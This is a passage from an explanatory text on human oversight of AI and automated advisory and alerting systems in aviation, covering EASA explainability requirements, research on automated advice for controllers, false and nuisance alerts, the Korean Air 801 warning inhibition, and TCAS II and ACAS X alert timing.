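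Two or three states linked to different actions, such as "use", "cross-check" and "do not use", may be a better way to show the AI's confidence than precise percentages. A pilot close to the ground has no time to consider the difference between 88% and 93%. But the designer has to decide where one state ends and the next begins, and poor calibration would put those boundaries in the wrong places.

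### Whether the system is inside its ODD

A confidence figure is based on the conditions in which developers tested the system, and it may mean little in others. EASA therefore asks for a separate check that the system's inputs are within its operational design domain (ODD) (EXP-05). This check covers both the range of each input and the distribution of the inputs. For example, a runway detector's training data might include images with a low sun and images of wet runways, but almost none with both. A monitor that checked only the ranges would miss an image that combined them, because each condition would be within its range even though the combination was rare in training.

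EASA also wants the system to check its outputs against the performance expected in operation (EXP-06). In the landing example, this check might catch a calculated runway position that jumps sideways from one moment to the next. Without these checks, guidance in untested conditions would look the same on the screen as reliable guidance.

The pilot must also know how to respond to the warning. Under EXP-18, the training and instructions for end users must include procedures for handling the results of ODD and confidence monitoring. Under EXP-19, users must receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to correct the situation. An "outside ODD" light is not enough if the pilot has never learned whether to discard the guidance, cross-check it or abandon the landing. For AI in general, HFES (2025) similarly recommends that developers make clear to users any known limits on where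 a system applies.

However, ODD monitoring can check only the conditions that designers specified and that the system can measure, so the absence of a warning is weak evidence that the advice is sound. In the Hamburg scenario, the weather, runway and fuel figures for Hanover were all unremarkable. Monitoring those inputs would not have triggered a warning, because the trouble came from a factor that was not an input.

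The monitor can also fail silently, as the stall warning did on Air France 447. An ODD display should have a separate indication for "unable to check", so that a failed monitor does not look like good conditions.

### What to explain, and when

Confidence and ODD displays help a person decide whether to doubt an output, but an explanation may help them judge the output itself. EASA calls providing such explanations operational explainability. It sees a need for new explanations from Level 1B, where systems begin to help with choices, but not at Level 1A.

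Designers first have to decide which outputs need an explanation (EXP-10). Each explanation must be clear and unambiguous (EXP-11), and relevant enough for the user to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate (EXP-12). Based on EASA's suggestions, the explanation for a proposed diversion could include the goal, the circumstances the system took into account, the trade-off between cost and risk, and the source of the weather data. The source matters because two pilots may be looking at different weather reports.

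The amount of detail in an explanation should depend on the task, the situation, the user's expertise and their trust in the system (EXP-13), and users should be able to adjust it where the system allows customisation (EXP-14). Time pressure is a good reason to shorten an explanation, but trust is a more doubtful one. EASA suggests that people who trust a system may accept less detail. This is probably true, but they are also the people most likely to miss its errors, and giving them less detail could remove the information that would reveal those errors.

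EXP-17 requires the explanation to be valid, but EASA gives no method for showing that it is. This gap is serious for machine learning because software that generates an explanation after the fact can produce a plausible explanation that does not match how the model reached its output. If a system chooses an airport mainly because of fuel cost but its explanation cites the long runway, a pilot who checks the runway will approve the choice for the wrong reason.

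Under EXP-15, designers should define when explanations are available, and under EXP-16, users should be able to request more detail. Some explanation happens before the flight, in training. EASA calls what people learn there and later use to interpret the system's behaviour "latent explainability". During the flight, the system should inform the user before it takes an action that affects the operation. EASA's example is a system that can lower the landing gear by itself. The extended gear changes the aircraft's performance, mainly by adding drag, so the crew should know beforehand, whether or not they have to acknowledge the message. Otherwise they might be startled or try to correct a loss of speed they do not understand.

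The interface can show information with a long-term effect on the flight while the system is deciding or acting. As a rule of thumb, the more the information concerns short-term, tactical steps, the more it should come before the action. Explanations can come afterwards if the user requests them then, the designer has a reason to delay them, or the situation is too urgent for a real-time explanation to help.

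In an emergency, when an action is both short-term and urgent, the designer can mostly reconcile these principles by separating notice of the action from the reasons for it. A pilot whose aircraft is about to turn sharply to avoid another needs to know about the turn immediately, but can learn afterwards why the system turned left instead of right. Similarly, when the autothrottle changed to HOLD on the Asiana flight, the crew needed a few words about the effect on their speed much more than an explanation of the mode logic. How early the notice must come depends on how quickly people can respond, which is also the central problem in timing alerts.

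### When more information helps

People may reject good advice even when the interface explains it well. In *Strategic Conformance* (2016), Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested how air traffic controllers respond to advice that matches their own way of working. They recorded how 16 controllers resolved conflicts, in which aircraft were on course to come too close together. In a later simulation, the controllers received advice that appeared to come from automation but was either their own earlier solution or a colleague's different one. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often and responded to them faster, but they still rejected some of them.

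Controllers may reject even good advice for at least two reasons. They do not always solve the same problem in the same way, and they may be more critical of a solution when they think a machine produced it. A rejection therefore does not prove that the advice was bad or the display unclear. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) covers attempts to fit advice to the individual controller. Personalization could make advice more acceptable, but it might make oversight worse, because a system that copies a controller's habits can also copy mistakes that the controller is poorly placed to catch.

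More information can help people detect faulty automated advice. *Ecological Interface Design for Fault Diagnosis of Automated Advice in ATC* summarises a 2017 experiment by Borst and colleagues, who added explicit links between the controller's radar display and a diagram of the available solutions. In complex traffic, the links significantly improved people's ability to detect and diagnose faults in the advice. They also led people to take control from the automation whether or not there was a fault.

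Suppose a better display helps a controller catch five more faults in 1,000 pieces of advice, but also leads to 100 unnecessary takeovers. The extra work may be acceptable in light traffic, but in heavy traffic the takeovers could distract the controller from another conflict. Reporting only the faults detected would make the display look better than it is, while reporting only how often people follow the advice would make it look worse.

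Explanations can also increase trust without improving judgement. Ternus (2024) tested an advisory system for pilots and found that, in the second session, the group given more explanatory detail felt better informed about how much to trust it. This does not show that they trusted the right advice. In the wider research that Zhang and colleagues review, explanations have had mixed effects and often induced blind trust, even among experts. Displays of the AI's confidence have done better. But most of this research tested members of the public on simple tasks, so it may not predict how pilots would behave.

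One possible reason for the difference is that a confidence figure can help people decide where to look, whereas an explanation usually gives them more to read about every output. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as learning the system's strengths and weaknesses and looking for errors where it was weak. This evidence comes from participants' own accounts in workshops about grading, but a controller who receives a steady stream of advice must also decide what to check.

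IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, wants AI tools to enrich information about weather, traffic and workload while leaving strategy and final decisions to people. This is close to continuous support and is a sensible starting point because it helps controllers build their own understanding. But the red highlights in the diversion experiment show that enriched information can also steer a decision. A designer who chooses what to colour red has already made part of the judgement, so highlight thresholds need as much testing as recommendations do.

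### Practical rules for designers

EASA's specifications for large aeroplanes require flight decks that help prevent and manage crew errors, but EASA found no European requirement to consider human factors in the design of air traffic management equipment. In the United States, the FAA sponsored guidance for its own systems. *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025) covers air traffic control, traffic flow management and maintenance. It focuses on decision support tools, including those that generate alerts, help diagnose faults or recommend plans to resolve a conflict. The guidance is for the managers who buy these systems as well as the specialists who design them, which is useful because a buyer can require a feature before anyone has built the display.

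Layton and colleagues drew more concrete rules for this kind of tool from their flight-planning experiment. They advise designers to select data carefully, because pilots overlooked important information even in a fairly small set. Information needed for one decision should appear together. For example, showing rain and turbulence at different altitudes on the same display as the route would save a pilot from combining several charts from memory.

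The display should also make it obvious what it is showing. Some pilots planned the first part of their flight using forecast weather when they needed current weather, apparently without realising which was on the screen. A small label was not enough to prevent this mistake. An AI system that can show both measured and predicted traffic would also need to make clear which one is on the screen.

When a tool recommends a plan, Layton and colleagues suggest showing the best option of each kind, such as one route north of a storm and one south, so that the pilot has to look at the data to choose between them. The tool should also let people build and test their own plans, since experienced pilots reasonably disagreed about how much fuel to use to stay clear of a storm. It could warn the pilot about a route that passes too close to a developing hazard, or not suggest that route at all. Their experiment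 did not test these remedies, and they caution that people may fixate on the options they see and miss a better one.

The interface could also hold back its recommendation until the person has reached a view, as some pilots in the diversion study suggested. They compared this to a captain who asks for the first officer's opinion before giving their own. Three of the eight pilots who received recommendations in that study set them aside at first to think independently, and two of those three were the only ones in the group who considered traffic at Hanover, but the sample is far too small to settle the matter. Other research has found that delaying recommendations reduces overreliance, but people dislike the delay and get no help while they wait. Continuous support could help them during that time, unless an emergency makes the earlier preparation irrelevant, as the closure of Hamburg did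 for pilots who had mostly prepared for an urgent landing.

Designs that follow these rules still need to be tested on cases where their advice is wrong. Layton and colleagues chose the Texas storms for that purpose. They expected some pilots to accept the poor route because the computer recommended it, but were surprised when one pilot chose it without any recommendation. He had chosen each leg separately and never compared the whole route with the alternative. Afterwards he said that the western route was clearly better.

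## Which events should trigger an alert

Nobody can watch every display all the time, so designers add alerts for conditions that people must not overlook. The alerting system has to separate dangerous situations from ordinary ones using imperfect data. Four outcomes are possible. A hit is an alert about a real hazard, a miss is a real hazard without an alert, and a false alert is an alert without a real hazard. The fourth, correct silence, is by far the most common in aviation.

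*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) applies this scheme, called signal detection theory, to the conflict alerts that warn US controllers when two aircraft are about to come too close together. How often each outcome occurs depends on the system's sensitivity (how well it distinguishes hazards from ordinary traffic) and its threshold (how much evidence it needs before it sounds). Better sensors or algorithms can reduce both misses and false alerts, but moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

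### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is a real conflict, and a detector catches 99% of conflicts but wrongly flags 1% of the other encounters. In 100,000 encounters, it would catch 99 of the 100 conflicts and wrongly flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless encounters. Only 99 of its 1,098 alerts, or about 9%, would concern a real conflict.

The odds that an alert is right equal the odds of a hazard before the alert, multiplied by the hit rate and divided by the false-alert rate. Here that is 1/999 × 0.99/0.01, or about 1 to 10. When the detector gives no alert, it is almost always right, because only one of those 98,902 encounters is a conflict.

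This matters for machine learning because developers may test a detector on a balanced set, with as many hazardous cases as harmless ones. On 1,000 conflicts and 1,000 harmless encounters, the same detector would give 1,000 alerts, 990 of them right. Its developer could truthfully report 99% accuracy, but about ten in eleven of the alerts a controller received in service would be wrong. Similarly, if the developer trained the model on balanced data without correcting for this, an alert shown with 99% confidence would be right only about 9% of the time in service.

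A balanced set is still a sensible way to measure the hit rate, since 2,000 ordinary encounters would contain only about two conflicts. But measuring the false-alert rate takes far more harmless cases. For half its alerts to be right, this detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless encounter in 1,000. A test with 1,000 harmless encounters could not establish that, because a detector with three times that false-alert rate would still produce one false alert or none about 20% of the time. EASA's 2024 concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* lists the completeness and representativeness of training and test data among the main challenges. For an alerting system, representative data must include long stretches of ordinary traffic.

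The developer could also raise the threshold. The table shows the effect on the same detector over 100,000 encounters, assuming its scores for harmless and dangerous encounters follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Harmless encounters flagged | Conflicts caught | Conflicts missed | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 94 | 6 | 100 | 48% |
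| 0.01% | 82 | 18 | 10 | 89% |

Moving from the first row to the second removes 899 false alerts but adds five missed conflicts, or about 180 fewer false alerts for each additional miss. Allendoerfer and colleagues explain that air traffic alerts have a low threshold because a miss is far more harmful than an unnecessary instruction to a pilot. On a simple count of harms, a low threshold is right, since a possible collision is surely worse than 180 interruptions.

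The count assumes, however, that controllers respond equally well at every threshold. If they acted on every alert at the higher threshold (second row), they would deal with 94 conflicts. If they ignored one in ten alerts at the lower threshold (first row), they would deal with only 89. So the best threshold depends partly on how controllers treat alerts that are usually wrong.

Designers can also change which event the system looks for. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite research on car collision warnings that recommends alerting people to a more common event, such as a loss of safe separation instead of a collision. If the event were ten times as common and the detector equally good at recognising it, half the alerts in the first row would be correct. But many would concern situations the controller already had under control.

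### False alerts and nuisance alerts

The FAA's guidance on cockpit alerts, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), defines a false alert as one caused by a failure of the alerting system or its sensor. A nuisance alert is one that is inappropriate or unnecessary in the circumstances, even though the system is working as designed. Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2020), in *ATC Signaling Systems*, give the example of a smoke detector set off by burnt toast. The detector has worked correctly, but people call the alarm false because there is no fire.

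Machine learning blurs the FAA's distinction between false and nuisance alerts. A learned detector might flag two well-separated aircraft while every component is working, so nothing has failed in the FAA's sense. But there is no hazard, and a manufacturer that counted the alert as a nuisance would be hiding an error in its model. It is clearer to call an alert false whenever there is no hazard, whatever the cause.

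Allendoerfer and colleagues list several kinds of nuisance alert. The controller may already have told the pilot to turn, or may be relying on the pilots to see each other, which the software cannot detect. The alert may concern a neighbouring controller's aircraft, keep returning because of noisy radar data, or be too loud. At one FAA facility, investigators found that somebody had muted the speaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. A more accurate detector would not remove most of these alerts, because the system would need information about what the controller has seen and intends to do.

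The same researchers examined 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings from 22 US facilities to find out how common nuisance alerts are. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the conflict alerts in en route centres, which handle traffic between airports, and 44% of those at facilities nearer airports. None of these cases led to an operational error, such as a loss of the required separation. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time. The researchers estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were nuisances.

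A later paper on the same problem, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), puts the figure for en route centres at only 62%. The gap seems to come from different definitions. The lower figure matches the share of alerts that received no response, and adding the alerts that controllers had anticipated gives 87%. Neither is an exact count of useless alerts, because an alert that arrives after the controller has acted can still confirm that the problem was real, and a controller who did not respond may have overlooked the alert and been lucky.

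### How people respond to unreliable alerts

In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish two ways people can respond to an alerting system. Compliance is acting when an alert sounds, and reliance is not acting while the system is silent. In principle, compliance should depend only on how often the alerts are right, and reliance only on how often the silence is right. A controller using the detector in the first example would have good reason to doubt each alert but trust the silence.

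Researchers have tested this mainly with simulated aids. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had four groups fly a simulated drone on a demanding mission. One group had no help monitoring the drone's systems, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were 60% reliable, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses. The results were consistent with separate effects on compliance and reliance. In related drone simulations, false alerts were associated with poorer handling of system failures, while misses were associated with poorer performance on the pilots' other tasks. Pilots whose aid misses failures have to watch the gauges themselves, which leaves less time for those tasks.

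Other experiments show that compliance and reliance are not fully independent. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), false alerts reduced both, whereas misses affected only reliance. One possible reason is that people always hear a false alert but may never learn of a miss. When later researchers varied an aid's reliability between 55% and 100%, both kinds of error reduced both responses, although false alerts had more effect on compliance and misses had more effect on reliance.

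The experiments also produced conflicting results on how false alerts affect a person's other work. In a dissertation on conflict alerts, Colcombe found that higher false-alert rates worsened people's tracking and memory. But when student pilots in a similar experiment received more false alerts, they complied less and flew better, possibly because they interrupted their flying less often.

Working controllers may behave differently. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for a cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore true alerts or respond to them late because many earlier alerts were false. They used radar tracks from around 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course, and how soon. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities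 with more false alerts did not ignore true alerts or respond late more often, and those facilities did not have more losses of separation. Controllers often acted before the alert came. Ruskin and colleagues attribute this result to controllers' professionalism and constant engagement with the traffic.

This is more direct evidence about air traffic control than the simulations, but five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect. The result also may not hold where nearly every alert is false. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from 11 months in upper airspace in West Africa and judged 313 false. The paper warns that controllers might start to disregard other alarms too if they share a sound with such alerts.

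An average can also hide rare failures. Allendoerfer and colleagues report that the NTSB investigated 11 accidents between 2002 and 2006 in which it concluded that controllers had not noticed an alert or had not acted on it properly. These cases show that a true alert is sometimes not enough to prevent an accident, but they don't show that earlier false alerts were to blame.

The most likely explanation for the difference between the simulations and the field study is that controllers watch the traffic itself and use alerts as a second check, while the volunteers were busy with other tasks and depended more on the aid. Someone who oversees an AI-based system and steps in only when alerted is more like the volunteers, so the field study offers little reassurance about that job.

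### Warning, caution and advisory

Even a correct alert can do harm if it interrupts something more urgent. For large aeroplanes, section 25.1322 of both the American and the European certification rules ranks alerts by how soon the crew must know and act. The earlier American rule dated from 1977 and relied on coloured lights. The FAA replaced it to account for newer displays, sounds and vibrations, and the current version, the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), took effect in January 2011.

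| Category | When the crew must know | When the crew must respond | Colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Afterwards | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Not necessarily at once | Possibly, afterwards | Any except red or green |

Regulators do not always agree on what counts as an alert. According to an FAA summary of discussions between authorities, EASA thought that most failure flags on a pilot's main display, which show that a reading is unavailable, should count. The American, Canadian and Brazilian authorities disagreed.

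Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two of sight, hearing and touch. A pilot looking out the window may miss a light, and one talking on the radio may miss a tone. For the most urgent warnings, such as those about terrain, the FAA recommends a dedicated voice message or tone together with a display directly in front of each pilot, so that the crew know what is wrong without looking elsewhere. A voice message should still make sense if the pilot misses a word, so designers should not begin one with "don't".

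When several things go wrong at once, the most urgent alert comes first. Only one sound should normally play at a time, and a more urgent alert interrupts a less urgent one if waiting would delay the crew's response. The system can also combine alerts that share a cause. For example, after an engine shuts down, a single message can replace separate ones about its generator and hydraulic pump.

The same condition may belong in different alert categories at different times. If camera-based landing guidance leaves its operational design domain (ODD) while the aircraft is far from the airport, an advisory may be enough, but the same event 200 feet above the runway calls for a warning if the pilot has to take over at once. Under FAA guidance, designers may raise an alert's category in some phases of flight.

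An alert's category should depend on urgency as well as a learned detector's confidence score, which measures only likelihood. A 30% chance of a collision in 20 seconds needs a faster response than a 90% chance of losing separation in ten minutes. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend making alerts more conspicuous as a situation becomes more urgent. Colcombe found that grading alerts by likelihood did not offset the harm that a low threshold did to people's other tasks. That result is not direct evidence against grading by urgency, but it is a reason to test graded alerts before relying on them.

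### When to keep an alert silent

The FAA distinguishes between suppressing an alert, which silences it after it appears, and inhibiting it, which prevents it from appearing. Crews can generally suppress the sound or flashing light of a warning or caution after acknowledging it. Designers should inhibit an alert when it would be unnecessary, or when the distraction or the crew's response could itself be dangerous.

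Take-off and landing are the main examples of times when an alert should be delayed. If a message about a minor fault appeared late in the take-off run, a pilot might brake with too little runway left, even though the aircraft could safely fly. The guidance gives no speeds or heights at which to inhibit alerts, so manufacturers have to choose them and show by analysis and testing that the delay does not make the flight less safe.

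Crews also need a way to silence alerts caused by a failure of the alerting system itself. They must not be able to operate the control by accident or out of habit, and the cockpit must clearly show that the alert is off. If a crew inhibit an alert themselves, an indication should remain for as long as the inhibition lasts. These rules apply to cockpits, but an accident at Guam showed the risk of an organisation inhibiting a ground-based alert and then losing track of it.

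### Korean Air 801

On 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 approaching Guam at night struck high ground about three miles from the airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The radio signal that guides aircraft down the correct slope was out of service. The NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) attributes the accident to the captain, who did not brief or fly the approach properly, and to the first officer and flight engineer, who did not monitor him effectively. It also names the FAA's management of a low-altitude warning system as a contributing factor.

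The system was conventional automation that alerted controllers when an aircraft was too low or was about to be. When the FAA installed it in 1990, it covered a radius of 55 nautical miles. Controllers found it gave too many nuisance alerts, so the FAA modified the software to block every alert within 54 nautical miles. This change was supposed to be temporary. From February 1995, the system worked only in a ring one nautical mile wide, which was far from the runway and less than 4% of the original area.

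The FAA had two chances to correct this. Its evaluators noted the inhibition in July 1995, but only as an "informational" item that required no action. New software in April 1996 kept the same restriction, and an evaluation a year later omitted it. When the NTSB asked why the change had been made, the FAA could not give specific reasons.

In a simulation after the accident, the original settings produced an alert 64 seconds before impact, as the aircraft descended through 1,700 feet. The approach controller would then have had to alert the crew through the tower controller. The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds was long enough.

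That is plausible but not certain. The approach controller was on the telephone to another centre for the first eight of those seconds, and had stopped monitoring the flight. A separate system displayed a silent alert on his other radar screen about six seconds before the crash, but he did not notice it. The crew were also slow to react to alerts in their own cockpit. Twelve seconds before impact, an automated voice called "minimums", based on the aircraft's height above the ground. The crew would have been using a different altimeter, which measures height above sea level, and by that measure they were still above the minimum altitude for the approach. The NTSB still thought the call should have made them question their position. An immediate climb would probably have cleared the ground by about 450 feet, but the captain did not begin to abandon the landing until about four seconds before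 impact. However, a controller's message could have reached the crew well before the "minimums" call, when a slow reaction would have mattered less.

The FAA restored the warning system 17 days after the accident, with settings adjusted to reduce nuisance alerts. Controllers then received about 18 of them a day. Even at that rate, a working system would have given about 16,000 nuisance alerts between February 1995 and the accident, along with the one alert that might have saved the flight, so someone judging the system by its daily record would have seen little reason to keep it.

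Even after the alert was restored, the approach facility's procedures kept it from reaching the Guam tower. In September 1999, an FAA representative said that the tower was receiving the audible alerts. The NTSB enquired further and learned that the tower had the equipment but was not receiving them. The FAA corrected the problem on 24 October 1999, more than two years after the accident.

Pilots can create the same problem themselves. AVweb's *FAA Issues Notice Warning Pilots Not To Silence TAWS Alerts* describes an FAA notice about crews who inhibit terrain warnings because they become a nuisance during low flying. If the weather then worsens and the pilots lose track of where they are, they no longer have the warning that could prevent a crash.

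Allendoerfer and colleagues suggest that suppression work like the snooze button on an alarm clock. A controller could silence an alert about a situation they had already assessed, and the alert would return automatically if other criteria were met, such as the aircraft descending further. This would reduce repeated alerts without blocking alerts for every other aircraft in the area, which is what the FAA did at Guam.

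## How early an alert must come

An alert can prevent harm only if it leaves enough time for a person to notice it, understand it, decide what to do and act, and for the aircraft to respond. Before the alert, the system also needs time to sense the hazard and recognize it as one. A delay in any step leaves less time for those that follow. At Guam, a working warning would have come 64 seconds before impact, but two controllers and a flight crew would have had to respond within that time.

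Pilots on a collision course have much less time. Two airliners 6.25 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots cover a quarter of a nautical mile every second, so they meet in 25 seconds. Suppose they are at the same height and one pilot responds to an alert at that point by climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. With a pull-up of 0.25 g (a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity), the aircraft takes 3.1 seconds to reach that rate and gains about 39 feet. If the pilot begins 5 seconds after the alert, the aircraft then climbs steadily for the remaining 16.9 seconds and gains another 422 feet, for a total of about 460 feet. Waiting 10 seconds reduces the total to about 335 feet.

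Each second of delay reduces the altitude gained by 25 feet, but a weak response can reduce it by more. A pilot who begins after 5 seconds and climbs at only 750 feet per minute gains about 240 feet.

An earlier alert gives the pilot more time but relies on a less certain forecast. If the system's estimate of the other aircraft's vertical speed is wrong by 300 feet per minute, the predicted height is wrong by 125 feet after 25 seconds and by 250 feet after 50. Not accounting for the pilots' intentions often causes larger errors. An aircraft climbing towards another one usually levels off at its assigned altitude, a safe distance below. A system without data on the assigned altitude can misclassify this ordinary climb as a collision course, and this happens more often the further ahead it forecasts.

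### How TCAS II times its alerts

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), a form of conventional automation, is the clearest example of how designers have handled this trade-off. At least 25,000 aircraft carry it, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation. TCAS works independently of ground controllers. It sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, about once a second when they are close, and uses the replies to track their distance and height.

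TCAS gives two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory, announced as "Traffic, traffic", means the pilots should look for the other aircraft and prepare, but not manoeuvre. A resolution advisory is an instruction about vertical speed, such as "Climb, climb". Pilots must follow it even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

Both alerts depend mainly on tau, the distance between the aircraft divided by their closing speed. Tau approximates the time until they are closest. With a threshold of 25 seconds, the alert comes at 6.25 nautical miles if the aircraft are closing at 900 knots and at 2.1 nautical miles if they are closing at 300 knots. A fixed distance would give the faster pair too little time or the slower pair a needlessly early alert.

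Tau works badly when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. At a closing speed of 30 knots, tau reaches 25 seconds only when they are 0.21 nautical miles apart, or about 1,300 feet, and a small turn could then cause a collision. TCAS therefore uses a modified formula:

modified tau = (r − D²/r) ÷ closing speed

Here r is the current distance and D is a safety distance that depends on height. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, D is 0.55 nautical miles, and the slow pair trigger the alert at 0.66 nautical miles. For the pair closing at 900 knots, the change shifts the alert by only 0.2 seconds. A resolution advisory also requires the aircraft to be close in height, or on course to reach the same height soon.

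The thresholds increase with height. In the table below, the "target" is the vertical separation that TCAS tries to achieve. The last two columns apply the earlier calculation to an aircraft that starts level and climbs at 1,500 feet per minute.

| Height (feet) | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Target | Gain if the pilot begins after 5 s | Gain if the pilot begins after 10 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
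| 1,000–2,350 | 25 s | 15 s | 300 ft | 210 ft | 85 ft |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 s | 20 s | 300 ft | 335 ft | 210 ft |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 s | 25 s | 350 ft | 460 ft | 335 ft |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 s | 30 s | 400 ft | 585 ft | 460 ft |
| 20,000–42,000 | 48 s | 35 s | 600 ft | 710 ft | 585 ft |

The designers assumed that pilots would begin to respond within 5 seconds, with a pull-up or push-over of 0.25 g. With that response, the climb reaches the target in every band except the lowest. If the pilot takes 10 seconds, it falls short in every band but one. These figures assume that both aircraft start at the same height, but many already have some vertical separation. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems also coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. But in European radar data analysed by EUROCONTROL, both aircraft received a resolution advisory in only 16% of encounters.

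Longer thresholds would help the slow pilot, but the FAA notes that they also enlarge the protected airspace around each aircraft and can produce more unnecessary alerts. For example, an aircraft at cruising height may be climbing at 3,000 feet per minute to level off 1,000 feet below another. When it is 1,750 feet below, it is 35 seconds from the other's height, so it can set off a resolution advisory even though its crew are about to level off. At 1,500 feet per minute, it would not reach the same 35-second threshold until it was 875 feet below, and it levels off before then. This helps explain why the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) recommends slowing to 1,500 feet per minute or less for the last 1,000 feet when the crew know that another aircraft is near the next level.

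Such alerts are common. "Level off" was the first instruction in 64% of the resolution advisories in the European data, and more than half of these came when the aircraft was climbing or descending faster than 2,000 feet per minute. Olszta and Olson (2011) report in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* that some aviation organisations have wanted fewer resolution advisories, especially where they seem unnecessary.

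The traffic advisory, the earlier of the two alerts, is unnecessary much more often than the resolution advisory. In airline data, short- and medium-haul aircraft receive a traffic advisory about once every 14 flights but a resolution advisory only about once every 3,000. The higher rate is tolerable because a traffic advisory only requires pilots to look and get ready, not to manoeuvre. An early alert can be based on a weak forecast if responding to it takes little effort.

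### ACAS X

TCAS II's engineers wrote its rules by hand and adjusted them after simulations. For its successor, ACAS X, which the FAA has funded since 2009, engineers specify the outcomes they want to avoid and how bad each would be. A computer then calculates when to alert. The worst outcome is a collision or near-collision, but the engineers also try to limit advisories that reverse direction, send one aircraft through the other's altitude, or disrupt a flight that was in no danger.

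The computer uses dynamic programming, a method that solves a problem backwards from its last step. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this method can determine when to issue an alert. A collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an alert carries a penalty of 100. One aircraft is climbing towards another, and they will pass in 35 seconds. In 90% of such encounters, the climbing aircraft levels off within ten seconds and the danger disappears. In the other 10%, with 25 seconds left, the chance of a collision is 20% without an alert and 1% with one.

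The calculation starts at 25 seconds. If the danger is still there, staying silent has an expected loss of 20% × 10,000 = 2,000, while alerting has an expected loss of 100 + 1% × 10,000 = 200, so the system should alert. The calculation then steps back to 35 seconds. Waiting has an expected loss of 10% × 200 = 20, while alerting immediately has an expected loss of at least 100, so the system should wait.

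Slow pilot responses can reverse this result. Suppose a late alert leaves a 10% chance of a collision because many pilots do not respond in time. The expected penalty for that alert is then 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, and the expected penalty for waiting is 110. If an immediate alert would cut the risk to 0.05%, its expected penalty is 105, which makes it the better choice. The best time for an alert therefore depends on how pilots respond as well as on where the aircraft are.

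The real calculation covers far more situations, and engineers complete it before the aircraft flies, producing a large table of costs. An engineer quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation said the design used five variables to describe each situation. Every second, the system estimates the positions and speeds of the aircraft, allowing for sensor errors. It then looks up the cost of each possible action, including doing nothing, and chooses the action with the lowest cost.

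Engineers compute the ACAS X table from an explicit model of how aircraft move, and the same inputs always produce the same output. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a computing centre in Massachusetts, says that the system uses machine learning, which is misleading if readers take it to mean a model trained on examples. ACAS X is therefore good evidence about how to time alerts under uncertainty, but weaker evidence about overseeing a learned model whose errors are hard to predict.

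European researchers compared TCAS II with ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, in simulations.

| Result | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collision risk, as a share of the risk with no system | 4.9% | 3.7% to 4.2% |
| Resolution advisories in 12 million simulated flight hours | 1,624 | 638 |
| Very close encounters that set off a resolution advisory | 97% | 85% |
| Encounters with less than 5 seconds' notice from a traffic advisory | 71 | 104 |

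ACAS Xa reduced both the risk and the number of alerts, which moving a threshold in TCAS could not have done. Better position data from other aircraft and the timing of alerts both contributed. On recorded US traffic, ACAS Xa's alerts came within about 3 seconds of TCAS II's on average, but they tended to come earlier in dangerous encounters and later in harmless ones. The advantage grew when one pilot ignored the advisory, and the risk was then 47% lower than under TCAS II. US studies found a similar pattern, and ICAO put the reduction in near mid-air collisions at about 20%.

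The last two rows of the table are less favourable. In all the very close encounters without an advisory, the aircraft were converging very slowly, and the simulations showed no harm to safety. The shorter notice is more worrying, because a system that waits for better evidence may leave the pilot less time to prepare. TCAS II was also slightly more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system.

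European rules have allowed ACAS Xa since March 2025, but EUROCONTROL wrote a month later that it was unclear when the first equipped aircraft would fly in Europe. These results come from simulated encounters and recorded traffic, not from crews using the system, and they depend on how the researchers modelled the pilots.

### How pilots actually respond

The 5-second response is a design assumption that pilots often fail to meet. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, examined a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. They used two methods to assess pilot compliance with 1,176 initial resolution advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds.

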